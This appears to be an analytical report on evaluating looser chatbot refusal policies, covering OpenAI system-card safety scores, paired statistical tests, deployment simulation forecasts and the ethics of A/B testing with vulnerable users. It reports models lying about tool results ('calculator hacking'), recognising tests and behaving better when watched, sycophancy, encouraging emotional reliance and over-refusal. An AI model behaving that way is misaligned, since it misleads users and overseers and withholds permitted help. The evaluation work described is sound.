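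| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its harmful compliance. But this result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores without it gives about −0.40. This suggests a moderate trade-off among the other 20 models, although with so few, it could still be chance.

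Even a true correlation of zero would not mean that a developer can make one model refuse less without making it less safe. Skilled typists may be both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, models differ both in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how cautious they are. A comparison between models mixes these two differences, so it can hide the trade-off within each model.

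Tests on single models are better evidence, and they do show a trade-off, as with Fable 5.1's system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one defence cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 5.5% but made the model refuse 76% of harmless borderline prompts.

Changes in training can reduce the trade-off, however. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed the training to separate harmful requests more clearly from harmless ones that resemble them. Their method beat the next best by up to 14% on over-refusal and 1.2% on safety. The audit doesn't estimate how much harmful compliance will rise when a developer loosens a particular model, so the developer has to measure the rise directly.

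### The GPT-5.3 Instant release

In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model to GPT-5.3 Instant, which was meant to reduce needless refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.2 Instant on difficult conversations drawn from real use. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the same two models. The table shows the share of answers that broke no rule, for the topics whose scores changed most and those related to mental health.

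| Topic | March: 5.2 | March: 5.3 | May: 5.2 | May: 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.925 |
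| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.867 |

In March, the failure rate on these prompts rose from 7.4% to 13.4% for sexual content and from 7.7% to 10.5% for self-harm. For nonviolent illicit behaviour, such as fraud, it fell from 16.8% to 7.9%. OpenAI acknowledged the worse results on sexual content and self-harm, and said the results on violent illicit behaviour and graphic violence had low statistical significance.

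The May scores support that caution about graphic violence, where the new version now scored higher than the old one. The clearest improvement, for nonviolent illicit behaviour, disappeared because GPT-5.2 Instant's score rose from 0.832 to 0.947, slightly above its successor's. OpenAI warns that scores vary and that it always tests the latest version of each older model, so the model, the test or both may have changed. The falls for sexual content and self-harm grew. The May card also added a category for sexual content involving minors, where the score dropped from 0.908 to 0.845.

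OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than the older GPT-5.1 Instant, but this result is hard to reproduce. A simple average of the eight static topics in the March card gives 0.905 for GPT-5.3 and 0.909 for GPT-5.1, so OpenAI presumably weighted the topics or included the simulated conversations. However it was calculated, a higher average doesn't help a user who gets a worse answer about suicide, even if answers about fraud improved.

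These figures come from a test that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were handling badly, to leave room for improvement, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the hard prompts on harassment, but OpenAI estimated from replayed conversations that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary use would break the harassment policy. The March self-harm result means that the new version failed about a third more often in conversations resembling past failures, but it doesn't show how often such conversations occur.

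OpenAI also looked at safety while testing the model on real users, and saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. The online and offline results could both be right if the new version handles typical conversations as well as the old one but does worse on the hardest ones. Or the online test may have been too small to detect the difference. OpenAI gave no figures for this test. For the earlier GPT-5.1 release, it said the online measurements had wide error bars because bad answers in sensitive situations are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small. In that release, the offline mental health score of GPT-5.1 Instant fell from 0.944 to 0.883, while the online measure improved slightly, with low statistical confidence.

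OpenAI had good reasons to release GPT-5.3 Instant. Many people would get more useful answers, and the score for emotional reliance had improved. The offline tests probably also overstate how much forbidden content reaches users. OpenAI's later system cards say it runs these tests without the other safeguards around the model, and ChatGPT had one against forbidden sexual content.

The main evidence against the looser version was its self-harm score, which fell on both the fixed prompts and the simulated conversations. The only reassuring result came from an online test of unstated size. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people, so even a small worsening could affect many. In the medical tests, the new version also did 10.1 points worse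 on a measure of handling possible emergencies, especially on when to ask for more information before referring someone. The benefit was harder to assess because the system card gave no over-refusal score.

On this evidence, the release was defensible for sexual content if the extra safeguard worked, though OpenAI published no figures on the safeguard's performance. The release was harder to justify for self-harm. Running a larger online test, or delaying the release to fix the self-harm answers, would have inconvenienced users relatively little.

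OpenAI promised to investigate the mismatch between its offline and online results. It repeated the promise with GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August. This time, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor with simulated users in self-harm conversations. OpenAI again saw no increase online and released the model.

### How much worse is too much?

To judge whether a fall in a safety score is real, a developer should compare the two versions prompt by prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it runs both on 2,000 prompts and gets these results:

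| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 1,780 | 60 |
| **Old version fails** | 35 | 125 |

The old version fails 160 prompts (8%) and the new one fails 185 (9.25%). Only the 95 prompts on which the results differ tell the developer anything about the change. If *b* is the number of newly failed prompts, *c* the number newly passed and *n* the total, then

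- rise in the failure rate = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = 25 ÷ 2,000 = 1.25 points
- standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* ≈ 0.49 points
- 95% interval = 1.25 ± 1.96 × 0.49 ≈ 0.3 to 2.2 points

The paired design makes the test much more sensitive. If the developer had used a different set of 2,000 prompts for each version, the interval would have been about −0.5 to 3.0 points, and the worsening could have been mistaken for noise. Some of the 95 differences will be random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the old version twice on the same prompts shows how many random differences to expect.

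OpenAI used a paired test of this kind, McNemar's test, for GPT-5.5 Instant. The test checks whether newly failed and newly passed prompts are equally common, as expected if the change had no effect. In the example, a split as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time, so the worsening is statistically significant.

OpenAI then described every score without a significant change as "comparable" to the previous model's. That is a mistake if the aim is to show safety. GPT-5.5 Instant's hate score counted as comparable even though it fell from 0.904 to 0.827, which nearly doubled the failure rate on those prompts. A small test makes such a result more likely. Suppose that, out of 400 prompts, the new model failed 12 that the old one passed and passed 7 that the old one failed. The failure rate would rise by the same 1.25 points as in the example, but the interval would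 run from about −0.9 to 3.4, and the developer could report no significant difference.

Under a non-inferiority rule, a new version can't pass just because the test was too small to detect a worsening. The developer sets a margin in advance, the largest worsening it will accept, and releases the new version only if the whole interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the change in the example fails, because the true rise could be as high as 2.2 points. The test with 400 prompts fails too. If the new version were truly no worse and the same share of results changed, the developer would need about 5,000 prompts for a 90% chance of passing. For permitted prompts, the developer should use the same paired method to show that over-refusal has fallen.

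The developer should also compare each new version with an older one whose safety it considers adequate. If each release may be slightly worse than the last, several acceptable changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant only against GPT-5.3 Instant, and found their self-harm scores of 0.878 and 0.884 comparable. GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 0.936 in the same table.

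### Who should set the margin?

The margin is a judgment about how much extra harm is acceptable in exchange for fewer refusals, so no formula can produce it. The team that wants the release should not choose it alone, and whoever chooses it should do so before seeing the results. Outsiders would struggle to choose it without the developer's help, because only the developer knows how its test prompts relate to real conversations.

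Clinicians and people who have been through a suicidal crisis could reasonably help set a limit on the number of people affected. The developer's statisticians can then convert that limit into points on the test, and a safety lead who does not report to the product team can decide whether the new version has passed. In the earlier overdose example, 400 people in crisis asked the chatbot a question each week. If the test prompts resembled their questions, a margin of 1 point would mean accepting up to four more bad answers a week, and the upper end of the interval, 2.2 points, would mean about nine. Experts can discuss a number of people more usefully than a percentage. They also have to be involved before the company commits itself, which OpenAI's wellbeing council was not in the case of the adult mode.

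A margin of zero would require the new version to be demonstrably better than the old one on every safety measure, which would block many changes that help users. A margin of a point or so may suit topics where a single bad answer does limited damage. It is far too large for help with weapons, and an offline test cannot show that the new version stays within a small enough margin there. GPT-5.3 Instant scored a perfect 1.00 on biology, but OpenAI did not say how many prompts it used. Even with no failures on 300 prompts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 1%. For requests for help with weapons, the developer therefore has to keep a separate safeguard in place even when the model passes every test.

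## Can past conversations predict what will happen after release?

Difficult test prompts can show that a new version handles hard cases worse, but not how often such cases will come up in real use. Deployment simulation can estimate this before release. The developer takes real conversations with the current model, removes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. The developer can then study how the new model would have answered real users without showing them its replies.

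OpenAI published the method in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts with what happened after several releases. Those releases were general upgrades and did not deliberately loosen the refusal policy, so only some of the results apply to a change made to loosen that policy.

### The five steps

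1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
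5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

A forecast of 12 bad replies in every 100,000 can be proved wrong by what happens after release. Ordinary offline tests don't allow this check, because a score on difficult prompts doesn't predict how often bad replies will occur in actual use.

### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

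The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. These were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would give 20 kinds of bad reply. Eleven concerned harmful content or interactions, such as helping with self-harm or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search.

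The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. It therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### How accurate were they?

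Simulation's main success was predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of some forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts.

That lead is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures before or after and so predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

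Simulation also gives a numerical rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much more accurate than that, and others were much less accurate. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
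|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. This was predicted to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast error on emotional reliance matters more for a refusal policy. The forecast implied a slight improvement, but the real rate rose about two and a half times.

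The team also tested whether simulation beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Simulation showed no significant advantage when averaged over the 20 categories (p = 0.66, where a clear advantage would give a value close to zero). Before the team corrected a copying error in one of the GPT-5.2 rates, p was 0.20, also not significant. Simulation was closer in seven of the 11 categories of harmful content and interactions, but the published penalties add up to almost the same total for both methods.

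GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, so it was hard to improve on a forecast of no change. Simulation came closer than that forecast to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which categories will change that much, so it can't rely only on the good forecasts. But a deliberate loosening is supposed to change the model's behaviour substantially, so on the loosened subjects simulation should be more accurate than assuming no change.

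Sexual content is a worrying exception, because it is one of the subjects where developers have most wanted to loosen restrictions. At all three releases, simulation wrongly predicted whether the rate of sexual content would rise or fall. The team made each prediction by comparing the rates in simulations of the old and new models, again per 100,000 replies.

| New model | Simulated change in sexual content | Real change |
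|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.4 → 65.0 | 69.4 → 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

Two of the real changes were small, but at the GPT-5.2 release the simulated rate fell by a third while the real rate rose by two thirds. A developer that relied on this forecast would have expected the rate to improve, but it got much worse.

There is less evidence that the method can find unknown problems. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but the team ran it afterwards, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, so it is no use for rare requests for help with weapons.

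### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people write different things to the new model. To measure the first effect, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The user messages were the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of what users wrote, they compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies in conversations from its own period.

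The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was running the replays on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, since a web search run today doesn't return what it would have returned in March. In coding tasks, the team had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, with some success.

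Forecasts are also uncertain because problem rates change over time. The rate of a given problem often varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks. A developer should therefore replay its most recent conversations and be cautious about drawing conclusions from a small difference between forecast and outcome.

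Models can often recognise written tests and may behave better in them. Simulation has a clear advantage here because models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets. The advantage may be smaller for newer models doing more complex work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

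### A forecast used before a release

OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad answers on mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It forecast no significant change in any other category. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate of forbidden sexual content was still low and released the model.

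The forecast made that decision easier to examine than a benchmark score would have, because people can discuss a figure like 20 more bad replies per 100,000. But OpenAI used a loose significance test (a threshold of 0.1, with no correction for testing many categories), which makes chance findings more likely. The method also had a poor record on sexual content, though the simulation had improved by then, with a median error of only 1.2-fold when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations.

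Self-harm was among the categories where the forecast showed no significant change, although Sol had done worse in self-harm conversations with simulated users. A random sample of ordinary conversations includes few people in crisis, so for a harm this rare and severe, the forecast should not outweigh the result from simulated users.

OpenAI has not always completed the fifth step. It also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old version of the simulation running until it has checked them.

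### Can outsiders do it?

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations, but outsiders can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and people who got free access and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three newer models. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would do better on a given problem were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

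That is good enough for a rough outside check on a developer's claims, but probably not for approving a change. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the conversations in their sample have at most two user messages. They also suggest that people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Both are problems for testing a looser policy on self-harm or sexual content, where the riskiest conversations may be long and private.

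### What a looser policy changes

Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when what a model offers changes suddenly. OpenAI also names users adapting to a new model as a major concern. Neither tested a deliberate loosening of a refusal policy, so the argument here is inferred from how the method works.

The rate of harmful answers depends on two things for each kind of request:

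rate of harmful answers = sum over all kinds of request of (share of messages that make the request × chance that the model answers it harmfully).

Simulation measures the chance of a harmful answer from the new model, but the share of each type of request comes from conversations with the old one. People who know that a chatbot refuses something tend to stop asking for it or go elsewhere, so the stored conversations contain too few of the requests that only the new policy allows.

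Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 messages ask for something the old version almost always refused, and that the new version answers 30% of them harmfully. The forecast is 6 harmful answers per 100,000 messages. If users hear that the new version refuses less often and these requests become three times as common, the real rate will be about 18 per 100,000, even though the model behaves as it did in the simulation.

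The developer can't know in advance how much these requests will increase, but it can calculate how large an increase it could tolerate. If it accepts at most 12 harmful answers per 100,000 messages, the change stays within that limit only if the requests no more than double. It can then consider whether a doubling is likely, and count the requests after release. The checks on GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after launch, which may be too early for users to have discovered everything a looser model will do.

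Past conversations can also overstate how many requests the new version will receive, because people often reword a refused request and try again. A user may have made four attempts at something the new version would have answered the first time. The developer should forecast both the rate and the number of harmful answers, because if a looser policy attracts many harmless users, the rate may fall while the number rises.

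Another weakness is that the simulation stops after one reply. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but those experiments concerned ordinary upgrades, in which most replies change only a little. When an answer replaces a refusal, the rest of the conversation is likely to change too. For example, someone who asked about the dangerous dose of a medicine and left after a refusal might have responded to an answer by asking about body weight, then alcohol, and then how long it takes, and the stored conversation contains none of those later messages.

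Old refusals can also distort the simulated reply. If a stored conversation contains two refusals by the old model, the new model may copy them and refuse again, even though it would have answered the first request. The developer should therefore replay such conversations from the first refused message.

### Adapting the method

The most important way to make simulation more useful for a loosening is to replay many more of the conversations that ended in a refusal. If the old version refused 0.5% of messages, a random sample of 200,000 would contain only about 1,000 refusals. The developer could instead replay 20,000 refused messages and weight the result by their share of all messages. If the new version answered 200 of the 20,000 (1%) harmfully, refused messages would add 0.5% × 1%, or 5 harmful answers per 100,000 messages, to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind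 of weighted sampling for rare failures.

The developer can also have a simulated user continue a conversation from a real opening, which keeps the opening realistic and gives some idea of what would follow. If the policy used to be looser, as ChatGPT's was before its mental health restrictions, conversations from that time would show what people ask when they expect an answer.

As in offline tests, the developer should grade the new version's replies under both the old and new policies, because every newly allowed answer passes the new one by definition. It should also have people read a sample of the replies that only the new policy permits. The developer should count refusals in the same replies, so that the forecast shows the benefit of the change as well as its risks. OpenAI's 20 categories did not include over-refusal, although the method could measure it just as easily.

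### Whose conversations may a developer use?

Replaying past conversations can reuse messages about an overdose or a sexual problem, which people did not write to test a later model. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from companies that build on its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the replays, and OpenAI published only totals.

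These precautions are sensible, and the intrusion is small compared with trying an unproven policy on the same people. But general permission to improve models is weaker than the explicit agreement that WildChat's participants gave, and few users who grant it are likely to expect this use. Even with names removed, a neighbour may recognise the writer from a detailed account of an illness, a divorce and a job in a small town. For sensitive subjects, the developer should leave most of the reading to automated graders, limit how many staff see the text, and delete the copies once it has checked the forecast.

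Privacy protections also make the sample less representative. People probably use temporary chats, or refuse permission, more often when the subject is embarrassing or illegal, so the missing conversations may be the ones that matter most when loosening the policy. OpenAI also left out conversations with attached files, which would exclude many people who upload a lab result and ask what it means. Developers should treat the forecast as less certain for those users rather than use their conversations without permission.

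De-identification also means that if a replay reveals that someone was in serious danger, the developer may not be able to tell who it was. Any system for getting help to users in crisis therefore has to work on the live conversation.

### What happens after the conversation

Simulation predicts how graders will rate the model's replies, not what happens to the people who read them. The check after release has the same limit because it uses the same graders. If the graders overlook a certain kind of harmful answer, the forecast and the later measurement will agree, but both will be wrong.

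Grading past conversations, however accurately, cannot show whether an answer hurt anyone. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous may then throw away the spare tablets or swallow them, and the stored conversation may end with "thanks" either way. Replaying the conversation also cannot show what the person would have done after a refusal. To learn that, a developer would have to compare what happened to real users who got different versions of the model.

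## Is it ethical to A/B test a looser policy when some users are vulnerable?

An A/B test is the standard way to make that comparison. The developer gives the new version to randomly chosen users, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares what happens to the two groups. Unlike a replay of stored conversations, the test shows the new answers to real people, some of whom may be suicidal or underage and unaware that they are taking part. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the developer already knows about the new version and what the developer would do without a test.

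### The case for testing on real users

A developer that loosens its policy for everyone at once also tests an unproven change on its users, but on more of them and without a comparison group. In the medicine example, the looser version gave 200 more answers a week to people in crisis. If those answers were harmful and the developer took four weeks to notice, a full release would have produced 800 of them, compared with 40 in a test on 5% of users. Keeping a group on the old version also makes harm easier to recognise, because the rate of bad replies can change from week to week even if the model stays the same.

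Developers can also be wrong about which version is better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the education company Pearson randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages, but the students who saw none attempted more problems. Pearson drew public criticism for the test. Meyer and colleagues think few people would have complained if it had shown the messages to everyone, which would have been the worse choice. In a talk with the same title that year, Meyer argued that organisations that can run randomised tests, such as health systems, schools and businesses, often have an ethical obligation to do so.

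Testing a looser policy on some users is less risky than releasing it untested. That is a good argument against an untested release, but a weaker one against keeping the old policy for another month while fixing the answers to people in crisis. The developer chooses whether to release the change, so it can't defend a risky test merely by pointing out that it would otherwise have done something riskier.

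### Consent and the Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over consent to online tests concerns Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company filtered the friends' posts that 689,003 users saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that software hid some positive posts from one group, some negative posts from another, and random posts from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand.

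Facebook did not ask these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy, which everyone had to accept to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its research-ethics programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* to the paper. He defended the decision to publish but wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

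According to *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, one scholar, Meyer, considered the experiment morally acceptable and encouraged more like it, while another, Recuber, opposed this. The tiny average effect doesn't resolve this disagreement, because a few people who were already depressed may have been affected more. The average effect of a looser refusal policy could hide serious harms in the same way, because they are also rare.

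Accepting terms of service is weak consent to such a risk. Users learn from the terms that the product may change, but not that a particular change might affect how the chatbot answers them in a crisis. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* accepts that most platform A/B tests carry minimal risk, but recommends getting consent for tests on sensitive topics, or explaining the test afterwards if telling people in advance would spoil it.

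Outright deception makes an experiment less ethical. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated with people on an online forum, sometimes adopting false professional or trauma-related identities. The experiment ended after moderators, users and the platform's administrators objected. A chatbot with a looser policy doesn't deceive people in this way, but the paper's suggestion to consult the affected community still applies. For example, people who have been through a suicidal crisis could comment on a planned test before it starts.

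### Do people object to the test or to the policy?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants on how people judge A/B tests. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent deadly infections. Some read that the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

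Concerns about consent explained part of the difference. In the four experiments where the team analysed comments, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Under 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although that policy gave patients no more choice.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn interpret such results differently. In their six studies, reported in *Critical Condition*, people judged a corporate experiment no more harshly than the least acceptable policy in it. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) use an example to explain how Meyer's result could arise without any dislike of experiments. If 30% of guests can't eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% can't eat one with peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable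 to 60%. They also reanalysed seven of Meyer's nine scenarios by estimating which policy each person liked less. That policy scored 3.44 on average, and the experiment scored 3.48.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), Meyer's team then asked 1,955 new participants to rate both policies and the test, so the comparison didn't rely on estimates. In four of five scenarios, people still rated the test below the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. However, the aversion was far from universal, as 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

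None of these scenarios involved a chatbot or a suicidal user, and public opinion can't determine whether a test is right. But Mislavsky and colleagues' view suggests that a developer should not assign anyone to a version if it would be unwilling to announce that version's treatment of people in crisis as its policy for everybody. If it would defend both versions publicly, being open about the test may reduce the remaining objections. Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of Meyer's talk suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out.

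### Is there real uncertainty?

Research ethicists use the term equipoise for real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better for the people in it. Without equipoise, researchers knowingly give some participants the worse option. Even with equipoise, individuals may have good reasons to prefer one arm. Meyer and colleagues cite the historic trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour.

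A looser refusal policy changes the answers to many kinds of request, so a developer has to consider equipoise separately for each kind of request and each group of users. In the medicine example, parents and carers are probably better off with the new version, but people in crisis could end up better or worse off.

Offline tests can end this uncertainty. If they show that the new version handles self-harm worse, as they did for GPT-5.3 Instant, the developer should fix its answers on self-harm before testing them on users. A reassuring online result for typical users does not restore equipoise for the people in the hardest conversations, who have the most to lose from the test.

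Equipoise also can't justify testing answers that might help someone make a weapon or commit fraud. The likely victims are outside the experiment, get nothing from it and can't opt out. Developers should use A/B tests only for changes whose risks fall mainly on the users themselves.

The uncertainty also has to be about users' welfare rather than the developer's success. Teams often judge A/B tests by ratings, time spent or return visits, and these measures helped make the overly flattering GPT-4o update look good. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so they can't say whether heavier use led to these outcomes or the other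 way round. But a developer can't count extra use as a benefit without further evidence.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a live test of an AI sales agent, was better designed in this respect. It gave honesty and customer welfare the same standing as revenue, and its human auditors read conversations without knowing which version had produced them. However, only privacy notices and consent banners covered visitors, and the paper reports no external ethics approval.

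### When US research rules bind a company

The main US rules on human research, the Common Rule, generally require informed consent and approval by an institutional review board, a committee that weighs a study's risks and benefits. They apply to research that participating federal departments conduct or fund. *When HHS Regulations Apply*, a training course from the office that oversees these rules for the US health department, gives the example of a drug trial paid for by a private company. The trial may have to follow the drug regulator's rules, but it does not have to follow the Common Rule if it has no federal support.

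The Common Rule usually doesn't apply when a company pays for an A/B test of its own chatbot, just as it didn't apply to Facebook. It can apply if the company accepts federal money for the study. It may also apply if a university is a partner, because HHS, the health department, lets institutions commit to following the rule in all their human research, whoever pays for it. HHS also requires additional protections for children in research it supports.

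Some tests would not need full ethics review even in a hospital. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that ethicists may regard a test of a minor change in usual care as quality improvement rather than research, and that randomising alone may not make it research. This reasoning applies to a test of two ways to phrase a refusal, but not to a change that gives suicidal people information they could not previously get from the chatbot. A developer should seek independent ethics review for such a change even if no law requires it.

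### Should vulnerable users be left out?

Excluding people in crisis protects them during the test, but the developer then releases the new version to everyone without evidence of how it affects people in crisis. Clinical studies of chatbots have the same problem. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot that excluded higher-risk users, such as those with suicidal thoughts. Of its participants, 8% triggered at least one safety alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call from the study team. These results are reassuring for people like the participants, but the paper acknowledges that the chatbot still needs testing with higher-risk users. Under OHRP's account of research ethics, exclusion may also be unjust, because researchers should include the people most likely to benefit from the knowledge.

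Exclusion is also imperfect. Suppose that software detects 80% of the people in crisis in the medicine example and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Each week it would remove 320 of the 400 people in crisis, along with 980 other people. The remaining 80 could still get the new version. They would probably be the people who had said the least about their distress, so their conversations would reveal little about the 320. Age checks have a similar problem because they misclassify some minors as adults.

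A developer can avoid much of this dilemma by excluding from the test only the people it will also exclude from the release. If it permanently keeps stricter handling for everyone the software flags, the test covers the same kinds of people who will later get the new version, including the 80 the software misses. If the developer plans to drop the stricter handling at release, the 320 flagged users will get answers that were never tested on anyone like them, so it would need separate evidence about them first.

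### Asking people to take part

Such evidence can come from volunteers who opt in to early versions of the product. This is cheap and gives users a real choice, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and few will be in crisis. Someone who volunteered months ago may also be in a very different state when the risky conversation happens. Opt-in testing is therefore a better test of whether the new version is more useful than of whether it is safe for people in crisis.

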